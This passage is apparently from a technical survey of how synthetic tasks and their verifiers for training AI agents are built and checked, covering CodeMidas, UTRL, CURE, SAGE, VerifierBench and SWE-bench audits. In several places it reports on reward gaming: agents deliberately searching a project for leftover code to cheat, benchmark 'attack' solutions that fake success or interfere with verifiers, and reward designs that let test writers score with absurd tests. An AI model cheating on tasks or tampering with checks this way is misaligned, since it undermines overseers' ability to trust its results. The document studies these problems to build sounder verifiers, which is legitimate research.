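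The last condition is the difficult one. An agent that overlooks a possible mistake will probably write neither a rule against it nor a negative case that tests for it, so negative cases are better at finding badly written rules than missing ones. It would help to have a separate agent write the negative cases from the instruction alone, or to collect them from failed attempts by real models.

Negative cases also can't reveal false rejections. Yu and colleagues partly address this by replaying the planned actions, which must pass every rule, and then having an agent attempt the task five times. They keep the task only if at least two attempts succeed. The agent works from the instruction and did not plan the original actions, so it may find a different solution. Two successes show that the rules accept at least some independent work.

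Requiring two successes instead of one lets through far fewer impossible tasks. If an impossible task's rules wrongly accept 10% of attempts, independently, at least one of five attempts will pass 41% of the time, but at least two will pass only 8% of the time. The stricter filter also removes many good tasks that are hard. A task that the agent solves 20% of the time has only a 26% chance of being kept.

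The requirement has no upper limit, so rules that accept everything would pass it easily. Only the negative cases protect against that.

Yu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,954 examples, which raised its score from 7.0% to 14.0% on VitaBench, a test of coordinated use of services, and from 14.4% to 23.6% on Claw-Eval, a set of general assistant tasks. As with CUA-Gym, these results show that the tasks are useful for training, but they don't measure how many of the rules are wrong.

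### Taking expected results from working code

The agents in CUA-Gym and CrossEnv have to work out the correct result themselves. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this problem by starting from existing software. An agent finds a feature in an open-source project, describes what it does and deletes its code. The task is to write the feature again. The deleted code serves as the reference solution, and the agent that writes the tests runs it to get the expected results.

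Suppose the deleted feature lists the data files in a folder and skips hidden files unless the user sets an option. The test writer creates a folder with one hidden file and runs the original code with and without the option. It takes the expected results from these runs, so it cannot get them wrong by misunderstanding the program. It can still choose poor inputs, and it will treat a bug in the original code as correct behaviour unless the bug contradicts the description.

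The test writer works directly with the original code, so there is no information barrier here. The main danger is that the tests will require details that aren't included in the description. For example, the original may list files alphabetically, while the description doesn't specify an order. A test that compares the whole list would then fail a correct solution that returns the files in a different order.

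Ye and colleagues deal with this danger in a separate step. An agent reviews every check for requirements that the description does not support, such as the exact wording of an error message or the order of results, and replaces them with looser checks. If a check depends on an internal part of the original code and has no behavioural equivalent, the task is discarded. The revised tests must then fail twice on the project with the feature missing and pass four times on the original, each time in a fresh copy of the environment. The repetitions catch tests whose results vary between runs.

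These runs still cover only two versions of the code, as in CUA-Gym. The next filters add real attempts:

- An agent tries to cheat by searching the project for leftover traces of the deleted code, such as compiled copies. If a second agent confirms that the traces make the work unnecessary, the builders reject the task.
- A coding agent attempts the task four times, and a reviewing agent decides whether each solution meets the description. If a solution that it considers wrong passes the tests, or one that it considers correct fails them, it looks for a fault in the tests, and the builders reject the task if it finds one.
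- A frontier model makes several more attempts. The builders keep the task only if some succeed and some fail.

The second filter is the most direct check for both kinds of verifier error, because it examines individual solutions instead of comparing averages. But the reviewing agent sees the tests, their results and the reference solution before it decides, so it may go along with the tests or judge a solution wrong because it differs from the reference solution. A reviewer that saw only the description and the solution under review would provide more independent evidence, though it would have a harder job.

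To measure the effect of this screening, Ye and colleagues also trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 model on three sets of screened tasks and on about 8,000 tasks that had not gone through the cleaning, repeated runs or filters. The table gives the results on DeepSWE, an outside benchmark of software repairs, and on 200 CodeMidas tasks set aside for testing.

| Training tasks | DeepSWE | CodeMidas test tasks |
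|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 35.0% |
| About 8,000, unscreened | 17.1% | 40.2% |
| 1,000, screened | 17.6% | 41.3% |
| 3,000, screened | 19.1% | 43.2% |
| 5,545, screened | 21.7% | 44.7% |

On both tests, training on 1,000 screened tasks gave slightly better results than training on 8,000 unscreened ones. On a third benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, the full screened set led to a score only 0.6 points higher than the unscreened set did. Training on the unscreened tasks was still much better than no training, so a set of tasks can be useful even if many of its verifiers are faulty.

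Better verifiers are not the only possible cause of the difference. The last filter removes tasks that are too easy or too hard, which teach a model little even if their tests are perfect. Cleaning also removes leftover code that a model could copy. Separating these effects would require an experiment that drops one filter at a time.

### Comparing a strong solver with a weak one

Trial attempts can also guide the agent that writes the task. In the main system that Kulikov and colleagues tested, a challenger writes a question and the criteria for grading it. A strong model and a weak model then try to answer, and a judge scores their answers. The goal is a question that the strong model answers well and the weak one doesn't. If a question falls short, the main agent tells the challenger what went wrong, and the challenger writes another.

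For questions about computer science papers, the strong model had 397 billion parameters and the weak one had 4 billion, and each answered every question three times. The system accepted a question only if the strong model averaged at least 65%, the weak model averaged below 50%, and the gap was at least 20 points. Producing an accepted question took 6.6 rounds on average. Of the failed rounds, 80% failed because the question was too easy for the weak model and 13% because the strong model could not answer it reliably.

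The system accepted about 2,800 questions from more than 10,000 papers, and a final quality check reduced these to 1,300. The gap between the two models was 31 points on the accepted questions, but only 2 points on questions the same challenger wrote in a single step. The single-step questions therefore barely distinguished good answers from poor ones, and checking that each task agreed with its grading criteria would not have revealed this problem.

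This test catches some faulty verifiers. Criteria that accept everything or reject everything produce no gap, and criteria that score at random produce none on average. But with only three answers per model, a gap can appear by chance, and this becomes more likely when a challenger keeps trying until a question passes.

A more serious problem is that the strong model's success does not prove that the reference answer is right. Suppose the challenger and the strong model make the same subtle mistake, while the weak model reasons differently and happens to get the right answer. The strong model then scores well and the weak one badly, so the question looks ideal, and training pushes the weak model away from the right answer. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, which makes this a realistic worry.

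Kulikov and colleagues still got good results when they trained the weak model on the accepted questions. Its score on new questions of the harder kind rose from 36.6% to 63.2%, compared with 50.0% when they trained it on an equal number of single-step questions. But Kimi-K2.6 wrote the questions and graded the answers in both training and testing, so the weak model may have improved partly by learning to give answers that Kimi-K2.6 grades highly.

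A second experiment, on legal reasoning, is more convincing because it used an outside benchmark and had GPT-5 grade the answers as well. The weak model scored 28.0% before training, 37.7% after training on single-step questions and 44.1% after training on accepted ones. The single-step questions were too hard for the weak model, which averaged only 16% on them and often scored zero on nearly every attempt, so reinforcement learning had few differences between attempts to learn from. The system dropped the fixed thresholds and had a judge decide whether each question was suitable for training. The accepted questions were easier for the weak model, and the gap between the two models shrank from 56 to 42 points. A larger gap is therefore not always better, and the training gains may have come as much from more suitable difficulty as from more accurate grading.

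## Training test writers and problem solvers against each other

The pipelines described so far use feedback to revise individual tasks or tests, but they don't train the models that write them. Several groups do train the test writer, usually alongside the model that solves the problems. The solver keeps producing new wrong programs for the test writer to catch, and better tests can give the solver a more accurate reward.

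### Two properties the reward has to measure

A good test is sound, which means that correct solutions pass it, and discriminating, which means that wrong solutions fail it. If the reward measures only one of these, the test writer has an easy way to cheat. Suppose the task is again to count the equal pairs in a list, and the solver has written one correct program and one that compares only neighbouring numbers:

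| Test | Correct program | Neighbours-only program |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 2 → 7 | fail | fail |
| 1, 2, 3 → 0 | pass | pass |

If the reward counts only the wrong programs that fail, the first test gets full marks, as does any other test with an absurd answer. Rewarding only agreement with the solver's programs gives full marks to the second test, although it does not distinguish between the two programs. It can also reinforce the solver's mistakes. If most of the solver's programs compare only neighbours, a test writer gets a higher reward for expecting 0 for the list 2, 1, 2 than for expecting the right answer, 1.

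To reward both properties, the trainer has to know which programs are incorrect, and this requires a source of correct answers outside the two models.

### Searching for inputs that separate two programs

*Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of the problem by leaving out the expected output. Its agent receives a contest problem and two candidate programs. The agent can run code over several turns, for example to try the programs on small inputs, and then writes a generator for an input on which their outputs should differ. The reward is 1 if the outputs differ, 0 if they match, and −1 if the input breaks the problem's rules or the generator is missing. *ACE* (2026) describes a similar adversary that writes only inputs, although the solver's programs are also run on known tests.

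Computing the reward doesn't require a reference solution, but the training data depends on programs known to be correct. Where the official tests were not available, a model wrote inputs, and the builders ran several reference programs on them and kept the inputs for which a large majority of the programs gave the same output. This also filters out many problems with more than one right answer. The builders used the resulting tests, about 60 per problem, to check the input validators and to find pairs of model-written programs that give different outputs on at least one input.

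A large Qwen model attempted these examples, and a smaller one learned to imitate about 60,000 of its successful attempts. The smaller model then went through 400 steps of reinforcement learning on 10,000 difficult examples, including pairs that differ on very few inputs. On 500 examples set aside for testing, it produced more separating inputs and fewer illegal ones as training went on.

To evaluate the agent, the researchers had a solver write 64 programs per problem and ran them on up to 512 inputs. For each input, every program that produced the most common output got one vote. They submitted the program with the most votes. The table compares this method with other ways of choosing a program, using a Qwen solver with 30 billion parameters. CODET is the method of Chen and colleagues, in which the model also writes the expected outputs.

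| Way of choosing | USACO | LiveCodeBench | OJBench | ICPC-Eval | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any program at random | 62.8% | 66.2% | 28.9% | 16.6% | 33.2% |
| Reward model | 61.9% | 68.0% | 29.3% | 13.6% | 32.8% |
| CODET | 69.8% | 70.5% | 32.1% | 21.3% | 40.1% |
| Vote on random inputs | 70.2% | 70.4% | 34.1% | 22.2% | 40.1% |
| Vote on the agent's inputs | 74.5% | 73.7% | 34.9% | 25.8% | 46.4% |

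The agent's inputs beat random ones by 0.8 to 6.3 points. The largest gain is on Codeforces, but the researchers built that benchmark's tests with the same procedure as their training data. The results on the other benchmarks are therefore more independent evidence. Training also mattered more than size in a separate comparison on LiveCodeBench, where the trained agent's inputs gave 82.4% and those of an untrained model nearly eight times as large gave 79.5%.

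This evidence consists of benchmark scores and the rate of separating inputs, with no check of the winning outputs against known answers. The most common output on each input still wins even if it is wrong.

The agent may be more useful when a builder has a trusted program to compare with a doubtful one. In one problem, the solver repeatedly removes two neighbouring numbers from a list and scores the difference between them. The benchmark's tests had accepted two programs, but the agent found a list of seven numbers for which one printed 159 and the other 167. The highest possible score is 159, so the second program is wrong.

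### Anchoring the reward to a reference solution

*Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) describes UTRL, a system that trains two separate models on programming problems. Each problem needs a reference solution but no tests. One model writes a test suite and the other writes several programs. The system ignores any test that the reference solution fails. The discrimination reward is the share of programs that fail at least one of the remaining tests. In the paper's example, the reference solution passes three of five tests, and four of six programs fail at least one of those three, so the reward is 4/6, or 0.67.

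The test writer also gets a reward for soundness:

validity = number of valid tests / max(number of tests, τ)

where τ is the desired minimum number of tests. Without τ, a suite with one trivial test would get a perfect 1. With τ = 10, it gets 0.1. The total reward is a weighted average of discrimination and validity. The solver then trains on the share of valid tests that its program passes.

The absurd test in the earlier example gets no reward here. Without the reference solution, it would count as valid, every program would fail it, and the test writer would get the maximum discrimination reward. The solver would then be rewarded for printing 7. The review *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) notes that UTRL's adversarial training still depends on a reference.

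UTRL's test suites matched the verdicts of the known tests more closely than suites from the same model trained by imitation. Using its tests to choose among several programs improved accuracy 3.1 times as much as using the untrained model's tests. UTRL's solver performed about as well as one trained on the known tests.

In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train one model to both write tests and solve problems. Their method, Test Cases Scaling, introduces the two requirements for a test in separate stages. In the first stage, a test gets a reward of 1 if the reference solution produces the expected output and the test isn't copied from the problem statement. Once about 75% of the tests meet this standard, the second stage begins, and a test must also make a particular wrong program fail. Starting with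 the second stage didn't work well, because a small model almost never met both requirements and so had little to learn from.

One problem gives some of the scores during a football match and asks for the largest number of times the score could have been tied. The trained model tested a wrong program with the scores 0–0, 2–2 and 3–3. The right answer is 4, but the program counted the 2–2 tie twice and printed 5.

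The wrong programs come from the solver's recent attempts, so they change as it improves. The earlier *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) instead had a model introduce errors into reference solutions. Xu and colleagues score the solver only on the dataset's own tests, so an unsound generated test cannot directly distort its score.

They also trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on each role separately and compared the results on TACO:

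| Trained to write | Solved with one attempt | Solved when choosing among 16 programs with its own tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| Solutions only | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Tests only | 7.9% | 15.4% |
| Both | 12.3% | 20.5% |

Learning to solve problems barely improved the model's ability to write useful tests. Soundness alone didn't help much either. After only the first stage of training, adding a larger model's own tests to a known test raised accuracy from 35.8% to 36.7%. After both stages, adding them raised accuracy from 36.3% to 39.4%.

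Most of this evidence is the solver's benchmark score. Xu and colleagues also found that training improved how often the model predicted the right output for the benchmark's test inputs. But the model didn't choose those inputs, so this result doesn't show how many of the tests it writes itself are right.

After training, neither system needs a reference solution to write tests. A builder could therefore train a test writer on contest archives and use it on invented problems, but nothing would then remove its unsound tests.

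### Anchoring the reward to known tests

CURE, the system in Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, needs no reference solution, but it does need known tests for each training problem. A program counts as correct if it passes all of them. One model writes 16 programs and 16 new tests, and the system runs every program on every test. The reward for a new test depends on the correct programs:

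- If they all pass, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail.
- If any of them fails, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass.

Both bad tests in the earlier example get 0. The useful test (2, 1, 2 → 1) gets 1, and the test which has the same mistake as the wrong program (2, 1, 2 → 0) gets −1.

This reward could still be wrong in two cases. If none of the 16 programs is correct, the first condition holds trivially, and a test that fails every program would get the maximum reward unless the builders skip such problems. The known tests can also be incomplete. If a new test catches a bug they missed, it fails a program that was counted as correct, so the system treats the new test as wrong. UTRL would reward the same test, because it checks only whether the reference solution passes.

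Without known tests, CURE would need another way to identify correct programs, such as a vote, and training could then reward agreement with the solver's mistakes. Wang and colleagues leave label-free training to future work.

The reward comes from a formula for choosing between a correct and a wrong program by counting the tests each one passes. With enough independent tests, the correct program wins if

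μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b

is positive, where p is the share of tests that are correct, a is the chance that the wrong program passes a correct test, and b is the chance that it passes a wrong one. Shared misreadings make b large. If 40% of the tests are correct, a is 60% and b is 50%, then μ is −0.14, and writing more tests makes the wrong choice more likely.

In an experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model, a simpler reward for tests that all correct programs pass resulted in a = 42.2% and b = 14.7%. The full reward reduced these to 36.5% and 9.1%.

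On Codeforces problems, training with CURE raised the share of the 14-billion-parameter model's tests that were correct from 20.7% to 82.3%, and the share of problems it solved in one attempt from 7.3% to 12.1%. The researchers decided whether a Codeforces test was correct by running a program written by QwQ-32B that had passed all the known tests.

Training made the tests more accurate, but not always more useful for choosing among programs. On LiveCodeBench, the share of correct tests rose from 35.7% to 81.4%, but using the tests to choose among 16 programs raised the model's accuracy by 10.0 points, compared with 11.6 before training. The trained solver's programs may have become more alike, leaving less to choose from. The tests may also have become easier, since the prompt suggests starting with "an input you can reliably handle".

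### Correct tests on easy inputs

Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) studied this second possibility in *Correct Tests Are Not Enough*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to write five tests from a problem statement, using several reference programs and 5 to 19 wrong programs per problem to compute the rewards. They measured how many wrong programs the test inputs could expose if paired with the right outputs, and how many the model's correct tests actually exposed.

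| Training | Correct tests | Wrong programs the inputs could expose | Wrong programs exposed by correct tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 24.1% | 12.2% |
| 50 steps, no reward for exposing wrong programs | 47.0% | 21.6% | 14.4% |
| 50 steps, with rewards for exposing them | 40.7% | 24.4% | 13.7% |
| 75 steps, with rewards for exposing them | 42.5% | 25.3% | 14.2% |

Without a reward for exposing wrong programs, the model wrote tests that were more often correct but used inputs less likely to expose errors. Liang and colleagues checked this by having differently trained models predict outputs for the same inputs. A model rewarded for catching wrong programs with correct tests was 1.2 points more accurate than the one without that reward, so its lower accuracy on its own tests came from choosing harder inputs.

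The better reward depends on where the outputs come from. If a builder has a reference solution that can supply the outputs, revealing inputs are more valuable, and training only for correctness is a mistake. If the model must write the outputs itself, a revealing input may be useless. After 50 training steps with all the rewards, the model wrote the right output for only 3 of its 27 most revealing inputs. This study measures test quality against known programs and doesn't train a solver.

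### Choosing a program is easier than verifying one

Much of the evidence for these systems comes from choosing the best of several programs by counting the tests each one passes. A test that every program fails doesn't affect that choice, but it makes a verifier that requires every test to pass reject every program. CURE gives such a test a reward of 0, which is reasonable for choosing programs but too lenient for building this kind of verifier. Even if 82.3% of CURE's tests are correct, only about 14% of ten-test suites would contain no wrong tests, assuming errors are independent.

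A builder can reduce the damage by rewarding the solver for the number of tests it passes. Wang and colleagues used tests from their trained 4-billion-parameter model to reward a larger solver. The solver improved about as much as it did with known tests, but this doesn't show how many of the model's tests were right.

### Drift when a model writes its own curriculum

In *SAGE* (Peng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes whole problems and the answers or tests that verify them, starting from 500 problems with known answers. The same model plays four roles. The challenger writes a new problem and its verifier, the planner outlines a solution, the solver answers, and the critic rates problems and plans from 1 to 10. The critic is supposed to prevent drift, in which the problems gradually become worse or less relevant as the model learns from its own output.

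The critic rates only the text of a problem, and the system checks only that the verifier has a valid format and runs. The system has no reference from outside the model to confirm that a new verifier is correct. The challenger's reward is the average of the critic's rating (rescaled to 0–1), a format score, and the share of the solver's answers that the verifier rejects.

This can reward the challenger for writing wrong verifiers. Suppose a problem has perfect formatting and a rating of 8, which converts to 0.78. If its verifier is correct and the solver succeeds half the time, the challenger gets (0.78 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.76. If the expected answer is wrong and the solver never produces it, the challenger gets 0.93. The system withholds the difficulty reward from problems with low ratings, but a clear problem with a wrong answer can still get a high rating. Training doesn't teach the critic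 to judge better, since it rewards the critic only for correct formatting.

The evidence for SAGE is the solver's benchmark scores. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average score over nine benchmarks rose from 47.6% to 50.1%, and the LiveCodeBench score rose from 17.5% to 26.4%. A newer Qwen model's average rose only from 55.7% to 55.9%. Peng and colleagues do not report how many of the generated problems had wrong verifiers.

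In a longer run with a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy on validation problems peaked at 69.5% after 100 to 140 steps and fell to 61.6% by step 240. The pool of accepted problems grew from 1,136 to 20,532 over the run, with faster growth from about the time accuracy peaked. The paper suggests that the model became too specialised in its own problems. Wrong verifiers could also cause this decline if they accumulated, and the critic's ratings would not reveal them. The researchers chose to report results from around step 100, which they could do only because they had validation problems with known answers.

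## How often agent-written verifiers reject correct work

Most of the projects described so far report how well a model performs after training, which gives little idea of how many verifiers were wrong. VerifierBench, published by Yin and colleagues in October 2026, tests verifiers directly. An agent writes a verifier for a task, and the researchers run it on correct and wrong solutions the agent has never seen.

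The agent gets the same instruction and environment as someone solving the task. It has up to 90 minutes and can test its draft on solutions it writes itself, but it sees no reference solution, and no other agent checks its work. The error rates therefore apply to verifiers as first written, before the kind of filtering that a pipeline such as CUA-Gym applies.

### What the benchmark contains

The 222 tasks come from six existing benchmarks. In 95 of them, the verifier checks whether an agent called the right functions with the right arguments. In 80 "state" tasks, an agent works in a simulated bank, shop or set of apps, and the verifier checks its actions or the resulting state. The other 47 are code tasks, where the verifier checks a change to an open-source project.

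Each task comes with hidden test cases, 4,993 in all:

| Group | Cases | Right verdict | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | 222 | Pass | One designated solution per task |
| Valid variants | 1,344 | Pass | 840 changes of presentation and 504 different ways of solving the task |
| Ordinary errors | 2,629 | Fail | Unfinished work, missing steps, slightly wrong values, unwanted side effects |
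| Attacks | 798 | Fail | Faked signs of success, exploited gaps in the checks, interference with the verifier |

The score is the true positive rate plus the true negative rate minus 100, with each rate averaged over tasks. This equals J in percent if the verifier always returns a verdict. A crash or timeout counts as an error whether the solution is correct or wrong, so a verifier that never returns a verdict scores −100.

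### The main results

Yin and colleagues tested 19 models in the same harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. Scores ranged from 10.6 to 62.1. Every model's verifiers were better at failing wrong solutions than at passing correct ones. They passed 21.1% to 70.2% of correct solutions (the true positive rate) and failed 79.2% to 96.3% of wrong ones (the true negative rate). The table shows seven of the models, including those at the ends of both ranges.

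| Model | True positive rate | True negative rate | Attacks accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 7.4% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 13.5% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 13.4% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.5% | 96.3% | 3.6% | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 10.1% | 44.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 35.2% | 87.1% | 9.7% | 22.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 3.7% | 10.6 |

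The weakest model in the table accepted about half as many attacks as the strongest, but it also rejected nearly four in five correct solutions, so accepting few attacks does not show that a verifier is good.

The type of task mattered a great deal:

| Task type | Mean true positive rate | Mean true negative rate | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 79.2% | 85.8% | 85.2 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
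| State | 27.7% | 85.2% | 34.6 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Code | 40.2% | 90.6% | 76.9 (Kimi K3) |

On function calls, verifiers from eight of the 19 models accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones. On state tasks, no model's verifiers accepted even half of the correct solutions. This is worrying for builders of synthetic office and computer tasks, which resemble the state tasks more than the others.

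An older benchmark, *CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026), shows a similar split. It had 15 models write executable conditions that a program's inputs and results must meet. For single functions, the conditions were mostly too loose. Gemini 2.5 Pro's conditions accepted every valid case on 88.0% of problems but rejected every invalid case on only 54.6%. For issues in whole code repositories, the figures were 30.8% and 53.0% respectively. Some of the false rejections in repositories were technical failures, because the models often couldn't attach their conditions to the existing code.

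Language models that judge answers directly, without writing a program, tend to err towards accepting them, according to Gupta and Joshi. A program may be more likely to reject correct work because its author has to set the conditions for passing before anyone has attempted the task. But one model that judged answers directly erred the other way, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejecting 39.2% of correct ones.

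### More reasoning and other harnesses

Yin and colleagues tested whether more reasoning helps by having GPT-6 Astra write verifiers for all 222 tasks at low and high reasoning effort. High effort raised the score by 0.5 points in the common harness and lowered it by 1.3 points in Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent tool. Scores rose on code tasks and fell on state tasks in both harnesses. On function calls in the common harness, the high-effort verifiers accepted 63 more correct solutions but also 128 more wrong ones, and they rejected only three of the wrong solutions that the low-effort verifiers had accepted.

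High effort also used up the agent's budget of 20 runs in the task's environment, which covered both exploring and testing. In the common harness, the agent tried to exceed this limit on 77 of the 127 state and code tasks, up from 4. On 30 of the 32 bank and shop tasks, it ran out of runs before writing any of the verifier. This may partly explain why state tasks got worse, although the study doesn't test that.

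The choice of harness made a larger difference. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 66.2 in Claude Code, the best result in the study, compared with 54.0 in the common harness. But all four GPT models tested in OpenAI's Codex scored lower there than in the common harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 52.9 to 26.2. The harnesses differ in prompts, tools and reasoning settings, so these comparisons don't show which feature caused the differences.

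### Verifiers that fail every solution

A true positive rate of 67% means, roughly, that a third of the verifiers fail every correct solution to their tasks, rather than that a typical verifier fails a third of the correct solutions. Yin and colleagues call a verifier all-reject if it fails every solution tested on its task, right or wrong. In the records they analysed, which cover nine models, such verifiers caused 87.9% to 96.0% of each model's false rejections.

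In each of the reasoning experiment's four batches of 222 verifiers, 69 to 76 verifiers passed none of the correct solutions, 123 to 135 passed all of them, and only 16 to 23 passed some but not all.

In the low-effort batch from the common harness, 75 all-reject verifiers caused 551 of the 587 false rejections. The published counts imply that the other 147 verifiers wrongly rejected only 36 of 1,015 correct solutions, or 3.5%. Each all-reject verifier contributes 0 to the batch's score, so leaving them out raises it from 59 to about 89.

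Removing the verifiers that don't work at all also makes false acceptance, rather than false rejection, the more common error. Averaged over their tasks, the 147 remaining verifiers failed about 3% of correct solutions and passed about 7.5% of wrong ones. So the tendency to reject correct work comes almost entirely from the broken verifiers.

### A permitted lookup missing from a list

Yin and colleagues read the code and working notes behind some of these failures. In one task, the solver works for a simulated bank and must submit a credit card application and record a closure reason. The solver may also look up the customer's past disputes, which doesn't change the bank's records.

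GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier that was meant to catch solvers that make unrelated changes to the records. The verifier failed any solution that used a tool outside a list of allowed tools. GPT-6 Astra left the dispute lookup off this list, even though it was one of the public tools the model had been given. All nine correct solutions in the hidden tests use the lookup, so the verifier failed all nine for an "unrelated or unsupported mutation" (a change to the data), without replaying any of them in the simulated bank.

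The agent had tested its verifier on a solution it believed to be correct. That solution didn't include the lookup, so the test could not have revealed the gap in the list. The test failed anyway, because the agent had used up its 20 runs and the verifier could no longer replay the solution's actions. The agent submitted the verifier and acknowledged in its final response that it had not finished checking it.

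Many of the other faults were just as small. In a shop task, the solver has to find the order with three office items. Two verifiers identified office items with a keyword list that didn't include headphones, so they counted two items instead of three and failed every correct solution.

### Why the agents' own tests missed the faults

The researchers found that 16 GPT-6 Astra verifiers rejected correct work because they enforced conditions that the tasks don't impose. Eight of these verifiers, including the one for the bank task, had never accepted a complete correct solution before the agents submitted them. The agents had tried to test them on one but failed to complete the test.

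The other eight had passed their self-tests, but the agents had tried only solutions that the faulty condition already allowed. Yin and colleagues call this confirmatory self-testing. In one task, the solver has to fix a bug in the web framework Django. The verifier failed any patch that changed a file named `__init__.py`, apparently to stop solvers from tampering with the tests. But files with that name can also contain ordinary source code, and all four correct patches in the hidden tests changed one. The agent had tested the verifier with its own patch, which changed a different file. It fixed several technical problems until this patch passed and its wrong patches failed, and nothing in the results suggested that the ban was a mistake.

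The agent needed to test its verifier on a correct solution that broke the extra condition it had added. More tests of the same kind would not have helped, nor would more wrong solutions, because the verifier might reject a wrong solution for a good reason and a bad one at the same time. Although they did not try it, Yin and colleagues suggest tracing every condition back to the instruction or the rules of the environment, then testing the verifier on solutions that vary whatever the instruction and rules leave open.

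Carrying out the task can also help. In another shop task, the solver has to exchange a pair of earbuds. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 made the correct exchange in the simulated shop and used the resulting state in its verifier, which accepted all nine correct solutions. In the common harness, a missing system command prevented the same model from running its tests. It worked out the expected exchange by reasoning alone, and its verifier rejected all nine correct solutions. Both verifiers rejected all eight wrong solutions.

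The researchers picked these cases to explain known failures, so the even split between the two kinds of self-test isn't evidence of how common each kind is.

### Checking the benchmark's own verifiers

VerifierBench can only be as reliable as its labels. Each hidden case has a label that the researchers assigned when they constructed it and a verdict from the source verifier, the one that came with the original benchmark. Either can be wrong, so the researchers put both through six checks:

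1. They ran the source verifier on every case and compared its verdict with the assigned label. They settled disagreements by going back to the task's requirements.
2. They ran it again from the same starting state to see whether the verdict changed.
3. They confirmed that each recorded verdict belonged to the right case and the right version of the verifier.
4. They looked for cases within a task that give the verifier identical information but have opposite labels.
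5. They confirmed that the cases would expose three useless verifiers: one that passes everything, one that fails everything and one that passes only the reference solution.
6. They used mutation testing, breaking the source verifier on purpose to see whether the cases noticed.

The last check tests the cases, not the agents' verifiers. Suppose a source verifier checks that a hotel booking has the right date. The researchers delete that check and run the cases again. If every verdict stays the same, no case depends on the date, and an agent whose verifier ignored the date could still get a perfect score. The researchers made 1,410 such changes across the 222 tasks, and each one changed at least one verdict.

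The researchers removed 45 of the original 267 tasks after an audit found faults in their source materials, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. In 35 of those, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed. In another, a check for malicious scripts on a web page passed if the browser failed to start, and the verifier for the last gave different results for the same solution. The other eight were five function-call tasks whose answer keys contradicted the published rules on leaving out optional arguments, and three code tasks in which a patch that did nothing could pass. So about one task in six had a faulty verifier, even though other researchers were already using these benchmarks.

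These checks can miss a requirement in the source verifier that the task doesn't justify. Mutation testing will confirm that the cases detect the requirement's removal, which makes the mistake look intentional. The researchers generated verifiers only once per configuration and ran no significance tests, so a gap of a point or two between models' scores means little.

### Tests written by people reject correct work too

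The code tasks in VerifierBench come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The solver sees the report and the code, and hidden tests check its patch. These tests come from the change that the project's developers made to resolve the issue. The developers wrote the tests to confirm that particular fix, so the tests may reject other fixes that work.

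The set exists because the original SWE-bench had serious problems of this kind. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, with three reviewers per task. For 61.1% of the tasks, at least one reviewer thought the tests might reject valid solutions. In one example, the bug report describes a function that ignores one of its settings, but the test requires a deprecation warning with exact wording that the developers had settled on in a discussion the solver never sees. OpenAI kept 500 tasks that all three reviewers found acceptable.

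This did not remove all the faulty tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details. For example, one test file imports a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a working fix fails if it has no function of that name. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One description, for example, covers a single bug, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

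OpenAI chose these tasks because a model had trouble with them, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) also points out. About 82 of the chosen tasks are flawed, so the rate for all 500 tasks in the benchmark is at least 16%.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The total includes tasks whose tests accept incomplete fixes, but some tasks reject correct work over trivial details. In an example reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding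 test is broken*, the description specifies one space and the hidden test requires two.

### Estimating false rejection across a whole benchmark

A single wrong patch that passes proves that a test is too weak, but a patch that fails doesn't prove that a test is too strict, because the patch itself could be wrong. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) give this as one reason researchers have found overly strict tests mainly through expensive expert reviews.

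They tried to automate the search with two language models from different companies. Each model reads a task's description and tests and looks for a reasonable correct fix that would fail. If both find one, the method flags the task. On 206 tasks whose quality was already known, it flagged 89% of the overly strict ones and 4% of the sound ones. Across the full benchmarks, it flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-bench Pro. One flagged task is to stop a date field from crashing when someone submits an enormous year. The test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0", although the description doesn't specify what it should return.

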